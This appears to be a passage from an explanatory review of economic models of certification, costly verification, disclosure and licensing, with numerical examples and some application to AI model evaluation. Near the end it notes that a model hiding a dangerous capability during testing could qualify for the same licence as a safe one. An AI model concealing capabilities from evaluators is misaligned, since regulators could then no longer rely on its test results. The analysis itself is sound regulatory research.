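As the cost of its test rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the certifier earns less. Once the cost passes one third, its earnings jump from 0.07 to 0.35. When the test is expensive, the certifier is more willing to reject doubtful applications and approve strong ones without testing. The applicant therefore stops aiming for a test and chooses evidence strong enough to win approval without one. At a cost of 0.35, the applicant's own trial exposes 249 of the 360 dangerous products, almost as many as the 255 the certifier caught with the cheaper test, and the certifier pays nothing for testing.

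The certifier benefits from having the test that costs 0.35, even though it never uses it. Without a test, an applicant would only need to raise the certifier's belief that the product is safe to 0.8, the ordinary approval bar, and the certifier would approve dangerous products so often that it earned nothing. Because the certifier could test, applicants have to raise that belief to 0.883.

A less accurate test can have a similar effect. If the test costs 0.15 and detects half of all dangerous products, the certifier earns nothing. The applicant's evidence raises the certifier's belief just enough to make testing worthwhile, so the value of the test only covers its cost. A test that detects only 20% of dangerous products earns the certifier 0.05, because applicants prefer to provide evidence that makes testing unnecessary.

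In this example, the certifier prefers a test cost of 0.35 to one of 0.15 only because it spends less on testing. The share of dangerous products it approves is slightly higher at 0.35. In a 2019 working-paper version, Bizzotto and colleagues make the stronger claim that cheaper or more accurate tests can lower both social welfare and the quality of certification, and that committing to simple testing rules can help. These results don't mean that certifiers should generally want bad tests. In the example, a free test would earn the certifier 0.40, more than any other in the table. The harm comes from tests that are cheap enough to use on doubtful cases but too expensive to use on every applicant.

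### Tests that can be as thorough as the certifier likes

The result depends on the certifier having only two options, the 75% test or no test, because the applicant exploits the gap between them. Matysková and Montes study a certifier that can gather any amount of information, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. They find there is always an equilibrium in which the certifier gathers none.

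A certifier with a flexible test keeps investigating until its belief falls low enough to reject or rises high enough to approve. These two stopping points do not depend on its initial belief. The applicant can work them out in advance and, since its own evidence is free, can move the certifier's belief directly to those points or beyond them. Further testing is then not worth its cost to the certifier. As with the test that cost 0.35, the possibility of testing matters even though no test takes place.

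In one of Matysková and Montes's examples, a buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. The parameter λ is the price of information. When λ is 1, the buyer stops investigating and buys once they believe the product is good with probability 0.73. When λ is 0.5, this threshold is 0.88. If the buyer's initial belief is 0.4, the seller provides evidence that either proves the product bad or raises the belief exactly to the threshold. Halving the price of information lowers the chance of a sale from 55% to 45% and raises the buyer's average gain from 0.25 to 0.35.

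With two types and two decisions, if the applicant benefits from persuasion at all, a cheaper flexible test never hurts the certifier and can only hurt the applicant. Matysková and Montes conclude that Bizzotto and colleagues get the opposite result because their test is rigid. Most licensing agencies can run some standard laboratory trials or model evaluations, which are closer to the rigid case, and some open-ended investigations by expert staff, which are closer to the flexible one.

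A flexible test can still hurt the certifier if the certifier has more than two decisions to choose from. Matysková and Montes give an example with five responses, ranging from strong action in one direction to strong action in the other. The informed party and the decision-maker agree on the direction, but the informed party wants a mild response and the decision-maker, once certain, prefers a strong one. The informed party therefore leaves some doubt. If the decision-maker cannot investigate, the evidence moves the decision-maker's belief from 0.5 to either 0.125 or 0.875. If investigating is fairly easy (λ of about 6), the evidence moves the belief only to 0.21 or 0.79, because anything more would prompt the decision-maker to find out the rest, so the decision-maker ends up less informed. If investigating becomes easier still, the informed party reveals everything. A licensing agency that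 can attach conditions or suspend a product has more than two options, so this case may apply to it, provided the firm fears a severe response more than it wants the agency to know the truth.

### Applicants who pay for their evidence

Unlike the models above, *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) assumes that the applicant must pay to produce evidence. Each member of the audience can also pay a privately known cost to learn the applicant's true type with certainty. Such a check can hurt the applicant by overturning an approval after good news, or help it by revealing after bad news that the product was good. If evidence is expensive, the applicant may prefer to produce less of it and rely partly on the audience's checks.

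This example puts numbers into their model, with a single certifier as the audience. The certifier's initial belief is 0.3. Wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting each cost it 1, so its approval bar is 0.5. Its cost of checking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.56, averaging 0.28. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, and evidence costs the applicant 2.1 times the variance of the resulting beliefs. The table shows what happens when the average cost of checking falls to 0.25.

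| | Checks cost 0.28 on average | Checks cost 0.25 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's evidence | Moves belief to 0 or 0.5 | None |
| Certifier checks | 54% of cases | 60% of cases |
| Wrong decisions | 3% | 12% |
| Certifier's spending on checks | 0.135 | 0.09 |
| Certifier's total loss | 0.165 | 0.21 |
| Applicant's payoff | 0.204 | 0.18 |

When checks are more expensive, the applicant's evidence raises its chance of approval from 16% to 33%, a gain of 0.17 that exceeds the evidence's cost of 0.126. With cheaper checks, the same evidence would raise the chance from 18% to only 30%. That gain of 0.12 is less than the cost, so the applicant provides no evidence. The certifier then checks more often, but without the applicant's evidence it makes four times as many wrong decisions, and both sides end up worse off.

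The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of how well informed a certifier is. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that such losses occur for some range of costs at every initial belief below the approval bar. The range can be narrow, and elsewhere in their model cheaper checks lead to more disclosure or leave the applicant better off. They also report a contrasting result by Yang (2026), who studies a product with a continuous range of qualities. In that model, cheaper verification never makes a correct decision less likely when all qualities are equally likely.

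It also matters when the certifier decides whether to check. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the certifier sees the evidence first, so it can concentrate on doubtful cases. They contrast this with a model by Pramanik and colleagues (2026), in which the certifier sees what kind of evidence the applicant will produce but must commit to a rate of checking before the result arrives.

### Applicants who already know their type

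An applicant with internal test results may know quite well whether its product is safe. To cover this case, suppose that 700 of 1,000 products are safe and that some applicants with safe products have hard proof of it. The other applicants, including all 300 with dangerous products, have none. The certifier has the original test, which costs 0.15 and detects 75% of dangerous products. If every applicant with proof discloses it, the outcome depends on how many have it.

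| Safe applicants with proof | Belief after silence | Response to silence | Safe products approved | Dangerous products approved | Certifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | Tests | 700 | 75 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.62 | Tests | 700 | 75 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.54 | Rejects untested | 350 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.19 | Rejects untested | 630 | 0 | 0.63 |

Silence is much less damaging when the certifier can test. When 30% of safe applicants have proof, the certifier's belief that a silent applicant is safe is 0.62. A certifier with a test approves all 490 safe products whose makers cannot prove safety, which it would otherwise reject. Even if nobody can prove safety, as may be true of AI models that lack a dangerous capability, the certifier can approve the safe products instead of refusing everybody. But at a belief of 0.7, a test that costs 0.15 is not worth running if it detects less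 than about 54% of dangerous products.

This protection ends abruptly once more than 42% of safe applicants have proof. The certifier's belief that a silent applicant is safe then drops below 0.575, so it stops testing silent applicants. The number of safe products it approves falls from 700 to 294, though its own earnings barely change at that point. When 50% have proof, it earns more than it did at 30% but turns away half of all safe products. A certifier judged by its average results would not notice the harm to a small firm that has a safe product but no means of documenting it.

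The table's figures also depend on applicants with proof disclosing it. Because the test never fails a safe product, a safe applicant who expects to be tested gains nothing by disclosing. If disclosure has even a small cost, applicants with proof will stay silent at the 30% level and wait for the test. The certifier then has to test all 1,000 products, and its earnings fall from 0.28 to 0.25.

At the 50% level, two equilibria exist:

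- Everyone with proof discloses it. The certifier takes silence as a bad sign and rejects silent applicants, so disclosure is necessary. It earns 0.35 per applicant, less nothing for tests.
- Everyone stays silent. The certifier still believes that a silent applicant is safe with probability 0.7, so it tests them all. Safe applicants pass without having paid to disclose anything, and the certifier earns 0.25.

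The certifier prefers the equilibrium in which applicants disclose their proof, while safe applicants without proof need the one in which everyone stays silent. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. A less reliable test makes disclosure more attractive. If the test wrongly failed 10% of safe products, an applicant with proof would disclose it whenever disclosure cost less than 10% of the licence's value.

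A certifier that designs its test with this in mind may not choose the most informative one. Lichtig and Mass find that when a test has a limited number of possible results, the most informative test has no randomness, but the best test for the certifier has some. The certifier gives up some precision to make disclosure more attractive.

Applicants who know they are good may also spend money to influence how thoroughly the certifier tests them. *Testing the sender* (2021) models a worker who knows whether he suits a job and can take a costly action to signal it, after which the firm may test him. A well-suited worker is more likely to pass an exacting test, so he is willing to take the costly action to raise the firm's expectations. The paper measures how well the firm tells workers apart by how much likelier it is to hire a suitable worker than an unsuitable one. This difference is small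 when the firm's expectations are low or high and largest in between. The licensing example shows a cruder version of this pattern. The certifier rejects everyone if it believes the probability that a product is safe is below 0.575, and approves everyone if it believes the probability is above 0.95. Between those values, a safe product's chance of approval is 75 percentage points higher than a dangerous one's.

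### Information from other sources

Certifiers also learn about products from sources that neither they nor the applicants control, such as public benchmarks, journalists and other regulators. Like the certifier's own test, this outside information can discourage or encourage disclosure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better information to bring the other's belief closer to their own, on average. An applicant who knows the truth therefore expects outside information to pull the certifier towards it. This makes silence more attractive if the product is better than the certifier would assume from silence, and less attractive if it is worse.

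In the previous section's example, quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1, disclosure cost 0.1, and applicants below 0.2 stayed silent. The certifier valued silent applicants at 0.1, so it undervalued those just below the cutoff. If an outside source reveals true quality half of the time, an applicant can save the cost of disclosure and hope that the source reveals its quality anyway. The cutoff then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so twice as many applicants stay silent.

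The certifier judges quality less accurately once it can run its own test, even though the test is never wrong. Its average squared error is four times as large as before. Kartik and colleagues find more generally that better outside information can leave a receiver worse off when disclosure is costly.

The effect reverses if hiding evidence is costly, for instance because a firm must keep its staff quiet. Suppose half of all applicants have evidence, disclosure is free and hiding costs 0.1. Applicants whose evidence shows a quality below 0.32 hide it. Their silence leads the certifier to overestimate their quality, so they stand to lose from outside information. If an outside source reveals the truth half of the time, only applicants below 0.23 hide their evidence.

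In financial markets, investors do their own research, and the share price reflects some of what they find. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, model a manager deciding whether to disclose news about a firm to such investors. When disclosure is costly and everyone knows the manager has news, better-informed investors make disclosure less likely. When the manager may have no news, better-informed investors make disclosure more likely, because they can better distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who knows nothing.

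Banerjee and colleagues then add public information that arrives before the manager decides. Earlier work usually found that this crowds out voluntary disclosure. If investors already know a lot, they have less reason to assume the worst about a silent firm, so silence becomes safer. Banerjee and colleagues identify two further effects:

- Investors rely less on their own research. A manager with good news can then count less on them to bid up the price of a silent firm, which is a reason to disclose.
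- Investors face less uncertainty, so the price of a silent firm moves closer to the cash flows they expect from it. When disclosure is costly, silent firms sell at a discount, and a smaller discount makes silence more attractive. When the manager may have no news, silent firms can sell at a premium, and a smaller premium makes silence less attractive.

Public information can therefore increase disclosure in two situations. The first is when disclosure has a high cost and investors' own information is precise. The second is when the manager may have no news and the public information is precise enough.

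Quigley and Walther (2024), in *Inside and Outside Information*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a regulator that designs a test to inform investors about a firm, such as a stress test of a bank. The firm can also disclose its own hard evidence. They find that the regulator should aim for "public speech and private silence" by using a test that gives firms a reason not to disclose.

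A simplified example shows how a test can do this. Suppose 54 banks are strong and 46 are weak, and investors value each bank at the probability that it is strong. A strong bank can prove its strength at a cost of 0.1, which leaves it with 0.9. If the regulator passes all 100 banks, a pass is worth only 0.54, so the strong banks will prove their strength separately and investors will conclude that the rest are weak. If the regulator instead passes the 54 strong banks and only 6 weak ones, a pass is worth 0.9 and the strong banks have no reason to disclose. The test has to reveal a good deal about the banks to stop the strong ones from disclosing, but it saves them the cost of disclosure and lets six weak banks keep investors' confidence.

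The two articles differ mainly because they address different questions. Quigley and Walther ask which test a regulator should choose when it cares about the effects of disclosure and can adjust the test to control them. Banerjee and colleagues take public information as given and ask how a manager responds as that information becomes more precise. The additional effects they find also depend on investors who do their own research and trade on it, so that a silent firm's price carries information.

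Neither model describes licensing exactly. A licensing body wants to make the right decision about each product, so it gains nothing from hiding weak applicants among strong ones, though it could still value a test that spares good applicants the cost of proving their case. It also has no share price to learn from. The work of Friedman, Hughes and Michaeli, which Banerjee and colleagues cite, may be a closer match. In their model, public information and voluntary disclosure can reinforce each other when a firm gains a fixed benefit once beliefs about it pass a cutoff, as an applicant does when it meets the standard for approval.

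### Features of equilibrium and what they require

| What happens in equilibrium | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The certifier tests only at middling beliefs | The test is costly, its result can change the decision, and the certifier has not committed to a testing rule |
| Evidence displaces the test, and more dangerous products gain approval | The applicant chooses public evidence before it knows its type, the test is rigid, and the certifier cannot commit |
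| A more expensive or less accurate test benefits the certifier | The same, with evidence that costs the applicant nothing and a choice of test that the certifier can commit to |
| The certifier never tests, but the possibility forces the applicant to provide stronger evidence | The test is flexible, its price does not depend on the starting belief, and evidence is free |
| Cheaper checks lead to less evidence and more wrong decisions | The applicant pays for its evidence, and costs fall within a particular range |
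| The certifier rejects silent applicants without testing them | Many safe applicants have proof and disclose it |
| Safe applicants keep their proof to themselves and wait for the test | Disclosure has some cost, and the test seldom fails a safe product |
| Better outside information reduces disclosure | Disclosure is costly, and the applicant expects outsiders to discover its good news |
| Better outside information increases disclosure | Hiding is costly, or outsiders can tell who is holding evidence back |
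| The regulator designs a test that keeps firms silent | The test informs investors, and the regulator prefers that firms do not disclose separately |

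## Rules the certifier commits to in advance

In the previous section, applicants could predict how the certifier would respond to each piece of evidence, and they supplied just enough to get the response they wanted. A certifier can remove this advantage by committing to its rule before anyone applies.

In the same numerical example, a safe approval gains 1, a dangerous one loses 4, and 70% of products are safe. Applicants do not yet know their type and can produce any evidence at no cost. Suppose the certifier binds itself to run no tests and to approve only if the evidence raises its belief to a bar *b*. Applicants then choose evidence that either proves the product dangerous or raises the belief exactly to *b*. The beliefs must still average 0.7, so a share 0.7/*b* of applicants reach the bar, and the certifier earns per applicant:

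(0.7/*b*) × (5*b* − 4) = 3.5 − 2.8/*b*

Without commitment, the certifier earned 0.25. It earns 0.55 if it commits to the previous section's bar of 0.95, and 0.70 if it commits to a bar of 1. With a bar of 1, it approves only on conclusive evidence, so it approves every safe product and no dangerous one.

Such a strict rule is hard to keep. Suppose an applicant presents evidence that leaves the belief at 0.95. The rule requires rejection, which is worth 0, although approval would now be worth 0.75 on average. The applicant and anyone waiting for the product will point this out. If applicants expect the certifier to give in, they will all stop at 0.95.

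The rule also fails if conclusive evidence does not exist, and it may not exist for showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. The certifier then rejects everyone and earns nothing. It can lower the bar to whatever the best evidence can reach. If that evidence raises the certifier's belief to 0.9, the certifier earns 0.39. If it raises the belief only to 0.85, the certifier earns 0.21 and would do better to test everyone.

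### Random audits

A certifier can also commit to a rule about its own tests. If it can punish applicants who fail, it may need to test only a random sample of applicants.

Suppose applicants know their type. A dangerous applicant gains *B* from approval and pays *F* if a test exposes it. The certifier tests a share *a* of applicants, and the test has detection rate *d*, so it catches a dangerous applicant with probability *ad*. Applying is worth (1 − *ad*)*B* − *adF* to that applicant, which is zero or less when

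*a* ≥ *B* / (*d*(*B* + *F*))

The table shows the smallest sufficient share when approval is worth 1.

| Fine | Test detects 75% | Test detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testing everyone fails | Testing everyone fails |
| 1 | 67% | Testing everyone fails |
| 4 | 27% | 67% |
| 9 | 13% | 33% |

Without a fine, a dangerous applicant has nothing to lose by applying, and a quarter of dangerous products pass even the better test. A non-refundable application fee can replace a fine. If the certifier uses the better test on everyone, a fee equal to a quarter of the licence's value reduces a dangerous applicant's expected gain to zero. A safe applicant who is sure to pass still gains three quarters of the licence's value.

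The certifier has to know the test's detection rate to choose the right share of applicants to test. Suppose it sets a fine of 9 and, believing that its test detects 75% of dangerous products, tests 13% of applicants. If the test really detects 30%, a dangerous applicant has only a 4% chance of being caught and expects to gain 0.6 by applying, so the audits deter nobody.

Higher fines let the certifier run fewer tests, but they do not reduce honest firms' average loss if the test sometimes fails a safe product. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a fine of 1, about 6.7% of safe applicants fail and lose 2 each, counting the lost licence. With a fine of 9, only 1.3% fail, but they lose 10 each. The average loss per safe applicant is 0.13 in both cases. A large company could absorb the rare big loss more easily than a small company could.

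Commitment matters because tests that deter dangerous applicants look wasteful. With a fine of 9, a committed certifier tests 13% of applicants and earns 0.69 per product. All the dangerous applicants stay away, so the tests find nothing, at a cost of 0.15 each. Anyone reviewing the budget could reasonably suggest stopping the tests, but then dangerous applicants would return.

If the certifier does not commit to a rule in advance, some dangerous applicants apply and the certifier tests some of the time. Of 1,000 products, 300 are dangerous, and about 37 of their makers apply. With that many, the certifier believes an applicant's product is safe with probability 0.95, which makes it indifferent between testing and approving without a test. The certifier's payoff is 0.55, compared with 0.69 when it commits.

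Raising the fine does not reduce those 37 applications, because their number depends on the certifier's own costs and losses. It only reduces the testing needed to keep that number from rising. With a fine of 1, the certifier tests 67% of applicants and approves 18 dangerous products. With a fine of 9, it tests 13% and approves 33. A legislature that wants a high fine to improve safety therefore also has to keep the certifier from testing less, for instance by fixing the share of applicants tested in law and funding the tests separately.

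### Checking only the claims that matter

Many certifiers cannot fine applicants and can only refuse what they want. Economists have studied similar problems, under the name "costly verification", since Townsend (1979), whose model allows payments between the two sides. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) removed the payments and studied someone who must give a single good to one of several claimants and can check each claim at a cost. Under the best rule, the giver names a favoured claimant in advance, who gets the good unless another claimant reports a value above a threshold. In that case, the good goes to the claimant with the highest value after subtracting the cost of checking.

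*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) applies the same approach to a yes-or-no decision. The decision-maker hears from several people with private information, cannot pay or fine them, and can learn the truth about any of them at a cost. Each person either casts a plain vote for or against, or makes a specific claim about how much is at stake. The decision-maker gives each plain vote a preset value, subtracts the cost of checking from each specific claim, and adds up the results. It checks a claim only if the claim is decisive, meaning that a plain vote from that person would have changed the decision.

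Suppose a firm wants approval and a group of neighbours opposes it. A plain vote from the firm counts as 2 and one from the neighbours as −3. The firm claims a benefit of 5. Checking the claim costs 1, so it counts as 4. This raises the total from −1 to 1, which changes the decision from refusal to approval, so the decision-maker checks the claim. If the firm had claimed 3.5, the total would have been −0.5. The decision-maker would have refused either way, so it would have had no reason to check.

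The preset value saves money, though it may seem too generous to people who document nothing. People with weak cases have the most reason to exaggerate. If a plain vote already gives them some chance of success, they gain less by lying, so the decision-maker can check strong claims less often. Erlanson and Kleiner suggest that the European Commission could use this idea in merger reviews. It could assume a standard efficiency gain even when the companies document none, discount claims that are expensive to verify, and investigate only the claims that would change its decision.

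A licensing body with only one applicant saves less on testing. If it would reject an undocumented application, every claim that wins approval is decisive, and the body has to check it. The audit formula also implies testing everyone when the test is perfect and there is no fine.

Erlanson and Kleiner assume that the decision-maker keeps to its rule. Nobody lies under the best rule, so the checks only confirm what people said, and a decision-maker that was not bound by the rule would be tempted to skip them. In their main model, they also assume that a check always reveals the truth, which no current test of a frontier AI model can do.

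### When commitment adds nothing

Some rules need no commitment because the certifier would want to follow them anyway. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006) studied an applicant who knows several facts about its case and a decision-maker who can check only one.

For example, suppose a product has three properties, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves approval if at least two are good. The certifier can inspect one property for free. Of 800 applicants:

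- If the applicant chooses the property to inspect, the certifier makes 300 mistakes, because everyone with a single good property shows that one.
- If the certifier chooses at random, it makes 200 mistakes.
- If the applicant names two properties as good and the certifier inspects one of the two at random, it makes 150 mistakes.

The third rule is the best available, and the certifier has no reason to abandon it partway through. If the inspected property is bad, the applicant was lying and its product does not deserve approval. If the property is good, there is a 73% chance that the product deserves approval, so approving it is right as long as wrongly approving a product is as serious as wrongly rejecting one.

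*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for applicants who choose which hard evidence to disclose. The certifier responds with a reward, and every applicant, whatever its type, wants the highest reward possible. The paper shows that the outcome is the same whether the certifier chooses the reward after seeing the evidence or commits to a reward policy beforehand. The result requires certain conditions on the structure of the evidence and on what the paper calls "the inherent prominence of truth".

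The earlier example of applicants who may have no evidence shows why. Quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all applicants had evidence, and the certifier valued silence at 0.414. That is also the best value to commit to in advance. If the certifier commits to a harsher value of 0.3, more applicants disclose, but it undervalues the half who have no evidence, and its average squared error rises from 0.057 to 0.066. If it commits to a more lenient value of 0.5, the error is 0.063.

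Commitment was valuable at the start of this section because the rule changed which evidence applicants produced. In the audit example, commitment made the certifier pay for tests it would rather have skipped. Neither effect arises in evidence games, where applicants either have evidence or they don't, and the certifier has no tests to pay for. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) also find that commitment is unnecessary in a class of problems with evidence, but Erlanson and Kleiner point out that this result does not carry over to costly verification. A certifier that only reads files therefore needs commitment less than one that runs its own tests or wants to influence firms' research.

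### Who pays for the research and who stops it

Research usually happens in stages, and the firm paying for it can give up at any point. Wald (1945) worked out what a single person should do if they both paid for the research and made the final decision. They should reject at a lower threshold and approve at an upper one, as with the flexible test in the previous section.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, divide these roles. The applicant pays for research, everybody sees the results, and the applicant gains the same amount from approval whether or not the product is good. The applicant therefore controls the lower threshold, where research stops and the project ends. The certifier decides on approval, and the upper threshold depends on its powers:

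- If the applicant can apply only once, the certifier must take or leave what it gets. The applicant stops as soon as the belief reaches the ordinary approval bar.
- If the certifier can keep asking for more research, it sets a higher bar, because it benefits from the results without paying for them.
- If the certifier can commit to a bar beforehand, it chooses one between these two.

The third result means that commitment makes the certifier more lenient. A high bar makes the applicant give up sooner after bad news. By promising a lower bar, the certifier gets the applicant to continue with projects that might still turn out well.

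The table gives a numerical example of the model, starting from a belief of 0.7. The certifier has the usual payoffs, approval is worth 1 to the applicant, and nobody minds delay. Research is costly enough that an applicant facing a bar of 0.95 spends, on average, about a third of the licence's value on it.

| Arrangement | Approval bar | Applicant gives up at | Approved | Certifier earns | Applicant earns | Total |
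|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner pays and decides | 0.88 | 0.22 | 73% | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Applicant can apply only once | 0.80 | 0.23 | 83% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Certifier commits to a bar | 0.95 | 0.42 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Certifier can always ask for more | Close to 1 | 0.7 (at once) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is an extreme case in which more research takes none of the certifier's money or time, so the certifier would never approve while any doubt remained. The applicant foresees this and does no research. In Henry and Ottaviani's full model, delay harms the certifier, so it eventually stops asking for more research.

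Even after committing to a rule, the certifier will be tempted to ask for one more trial when the belief reaches 0.95, since the applicant would pay for it. In the opening example, the temptation was to approve too early. A published standard can therefore protect applicants from a certifier that keeps raising its demands, and the public from one that approves too early.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that, if research is costly enough, society does better when the firm can apply only once than when the certifier commits to a bar. The certifier ignores the firm's research costs and its gain from approval, so it sets the bar too high. If research is free and nobody minds delay, the ranking reverses, because the certifier learns the truth even without commitment, while a firm that can apply only once stops once it has just enough evidence.

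This argument for giving firms more control depends on the certifier's losses including all the harm. In the table, applying once has a total of 0.69 and commitment 0.60. If each dangerous approval does 4 more units of harm that the certifier does not count, the total falls to 0.03 for applying once and 0.50 for commitment. The case for letting the applicant decide when to stop is therefore much weaker for products that could harm many people outside the market.

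The best bar also depends on the initial belief about the product, so one bar cannot suit every product. Henry and Ottaviani cite McClellan (2017), who finds that even for a single product, the certifier should start with a fixed bar but lower it gradually if bad news would otherwise make the applicant give up. The certifier never lowers the bar below the point where approval is worth nothing to the certifier. This rule would be hard to defend in public because it makes approval easier after a product has done badly.

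All this assumes the results are public. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome would be the same if the applicant saw the results privately and could prove them, as long as the certifier knew how long the research had lasted. A certifier needs the same information to correct for firms that report only their best results.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2014), an earlier version of the work, models applicants who misreport. The certifier commits to a standard for reported evidence. An applicant can exaggerate, but it expects a fine if the product later turns out to be bad, and the fine grows with the size of the exaggeration. Applicants always exaggerate somewhat, because the expected fine for a small exaggeration is almost zero. The certifier can work out the true belief at which they stopped and set its standard accordingly. For example, it might demand a reported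 belief of 0.95, knowing that applicants will stop at a true belief of 0.90 and exaggerate the rest.

In the 2014 model, the certifier prefers a limited fine to one so high that nobody lies, because applicants continue with bad projects for longer than it wants and the expected fine makes them give up sooner. For the same reason, a committed certifier may set a stricter bar than an uncommitted one, the reverse of the 2019 result. Where applicants give up too early, as in the later model, tolerating lies would probably do harm. A certifier therefore needs to know whether firms do too much or too little research to know which way to adjust its rules.

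A firm's initial private estimate also affects whether it applies. In Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, the firm can run up to two public experiments before applying. Suppose strong and weak firms are equally common and the certifier's standard is 33%. Suppose also that a strong firm's estimate rests on 3 successes in 10 earlier trials, and a weak firm's on 2 in 10. One public success raises the strong firm's estimate to 36% and the weak firm's to 27%.

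If both kinds of firm applied after one success, average quality would be 32.7%, just below the standard, and the certifier would reject them all. If only strong firms applied, it would approve them all, so weak firms would apply too. In equilibrium, some weak firms don't apply, and the certifier approves a random share of the applications it receives after one success. It therefore rejects some good products and approves some bad ones, even though everybody behaves rationally.

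When applying costs more, an application is more credible evidence of the firm's own confidence. With the numbers above, one possible experiment, and an experiment cost of 0.002, raising the cost of applying from 0.10 to 0.15 raises the chance of approval from 40% to 59%. However, Carpenter and Ting show that higher approval rates also let through more bad products, so a demanding application process does not by itself make approvals safer.

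The model predicts that after a short period of research, the certifier will approve more bad products from large firms, which can experiment more cheaply. After a long period, it will approve more from small firms, because their willingness to pay for more experiments makes them look confident. Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on new drugs submitted to the FDA over about 25 years and found consistent support for the less intuitive one, that errors fall with firm size under particular conditions. The data are observational, so other differences between large and small firms could contribute to the pattern.

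### Licences that only compliant developers want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies commitment to AI. The regulator cannot look inside a model and sees only a limited sample of its test results. It publishes a menu of licences and charges a fee to enter the market, rather than judging each model. Each licence states how much the developer may earn for each possible set of test results, up to a maximum. The developer knows how its model tends to perform, so it can work out whether any licence is worth the fee.

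The menu works perfectly if no developer with a non-compliant model can expect to recover the fee from any licence, and every developer with a compliant model can expect a profit from at least one. The fee is similar to the application fee in the audit example. If a licence pays either the maximum or nothing, a non-compliant model's chance of passing must be no higher than the fee divided by the maximum. A test that passes 25% of non-compliant models therefore needs a fee of at least 25% of the maximum.

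Singh and colleagues' main theorem is that a perfect menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant patterns of test results is closed and convex. A pattern is a probability distribution over results, and the rules determine which patterns are non-compliant. A closed set includes its boundary. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, so a random mixture of two non-compliant models must also be non-compliant.

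Suppose the rules require at least 75% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% for the first group and 60% for the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A service that sends each query to one of them at random scores 77.5% for both groups, so it passes. But a licence's expected payment for a mixture is the average of its expected payments for the two models. If that payment is less than the fee for each model, it is also less than the fee for the mixture. The regulator must either exclude a service that meets its rules or offer a licence whose expected payment covers the fee for at least one of the failing models.

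The theorem rules out perfect menus for many natural requirements. A checklist usually causes this problem, because a model fails if it misses any item. So does a minimum score for the worst-off group. A regulator can treat all the mixtures as non-compliant, but this shuts out some developers who meet the original rules. It can also replace the requirement with one that works, such as a minimum for a weighted average across groups, but then a high score for one group can hide a low score for another.

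Singh and colleagues describe mixing models as a way around the rules, but whether it is one depends on what the rules are for. Users of the mixed service above get 77.5% accuracy on average in both groups. That is an improvement on both models if the regulator cares about average accuracy, but no improvement if it cares about whether each model is safe.

A certifier can also base a licence on results that arrive over time, by treating each result as a bet by the developer. Suppose the required accuracy is 80% and the developer's stake starts at the entry fee. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.1 and each mistake multiplies it by 0.6. At 80% accuracy, the stake stays the same on average, so a developer whose model is at or below the requirement cannot expect a profit. At 90%, the stake typically grows by about 3.5% per answer. The developer chooses how much to risk on each answer,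 which places the burden of proof on the party that knows the model best.

In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, the rules prohibited three patterns of results, and a developer mixed them equally. A regulator that compared the mixture with each prohibited pattern separately granted a licence, but one that tested against every possible mixture offered no licence worth the fee.

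The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. An ordinary model often relies on the background to identify the bird, so it counted as non-compliant. A second model, trained to do well on the hardest group of pictures, counted as compliant. The entry fee was 15 and the maximum payment was 250. After 300 calibration pictures, the compliant model's licence rose to the maximum, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. The regulator had built its prohibited set from the ordinary model mixed with random guessing. The result therefore shows that the payments work as intended, but not that a regulator could catch a kind of failure it had not anticipated.

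The third experiment simulated developers whose models gave favourable predictions to two groups at different rates. The licence allowed a gap of at most 0.6 between these rates, but measured it with a simple statistic that overstates it, averaging 0.58 when the true gap is 0.5, for example. Non-compliant developers did not apply, but some who narrowly met the limit could also decide not to.

The guarantees rely on incentives, so nothing in the mechanism stops a developer from releasing a non-compliant model at a loss, perhaps to gain users or get ahead of a rival. The mechanism also defines a developer's type by the results its model produces. If a model hides a dangerous capability during testing, its results can match those of a model without the capability, and both would qualify for the same licence.

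## Controlled experiments on silence and on auditors

The models so far assume that certifiers draw the right conclusion from silence and that applicants expect them to. Economists test these assumptions in the laboratory by paying people to play the two roles. The sender, who plays the applicant, has private information and wants the receiver to judge it favorably. The receiver, who plays the certifier, wants to judge it accurately.

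### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders could disclose or withhold their information. If the unraveling argument held, all senders except those with the least favourable information would disclose. In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information.

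Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those expectations. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many thought too highly of senders who disclosed nothing. Senders were therefore responding sensibly to the receivers' mistake, and would probably have disclosed more to more sceptical receivers.

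These receivers did not get repeated feedback, which might have corrected their mistakes. A licensing agency gets feedback on only some of its decisions. If it approves a silent applicant's product, it may eventually learn what the applicant hid, but if it refuses, it may never learn whether the product was good. When the main worry is a rare disaster, the agency can go years without learning much even from its approvals.

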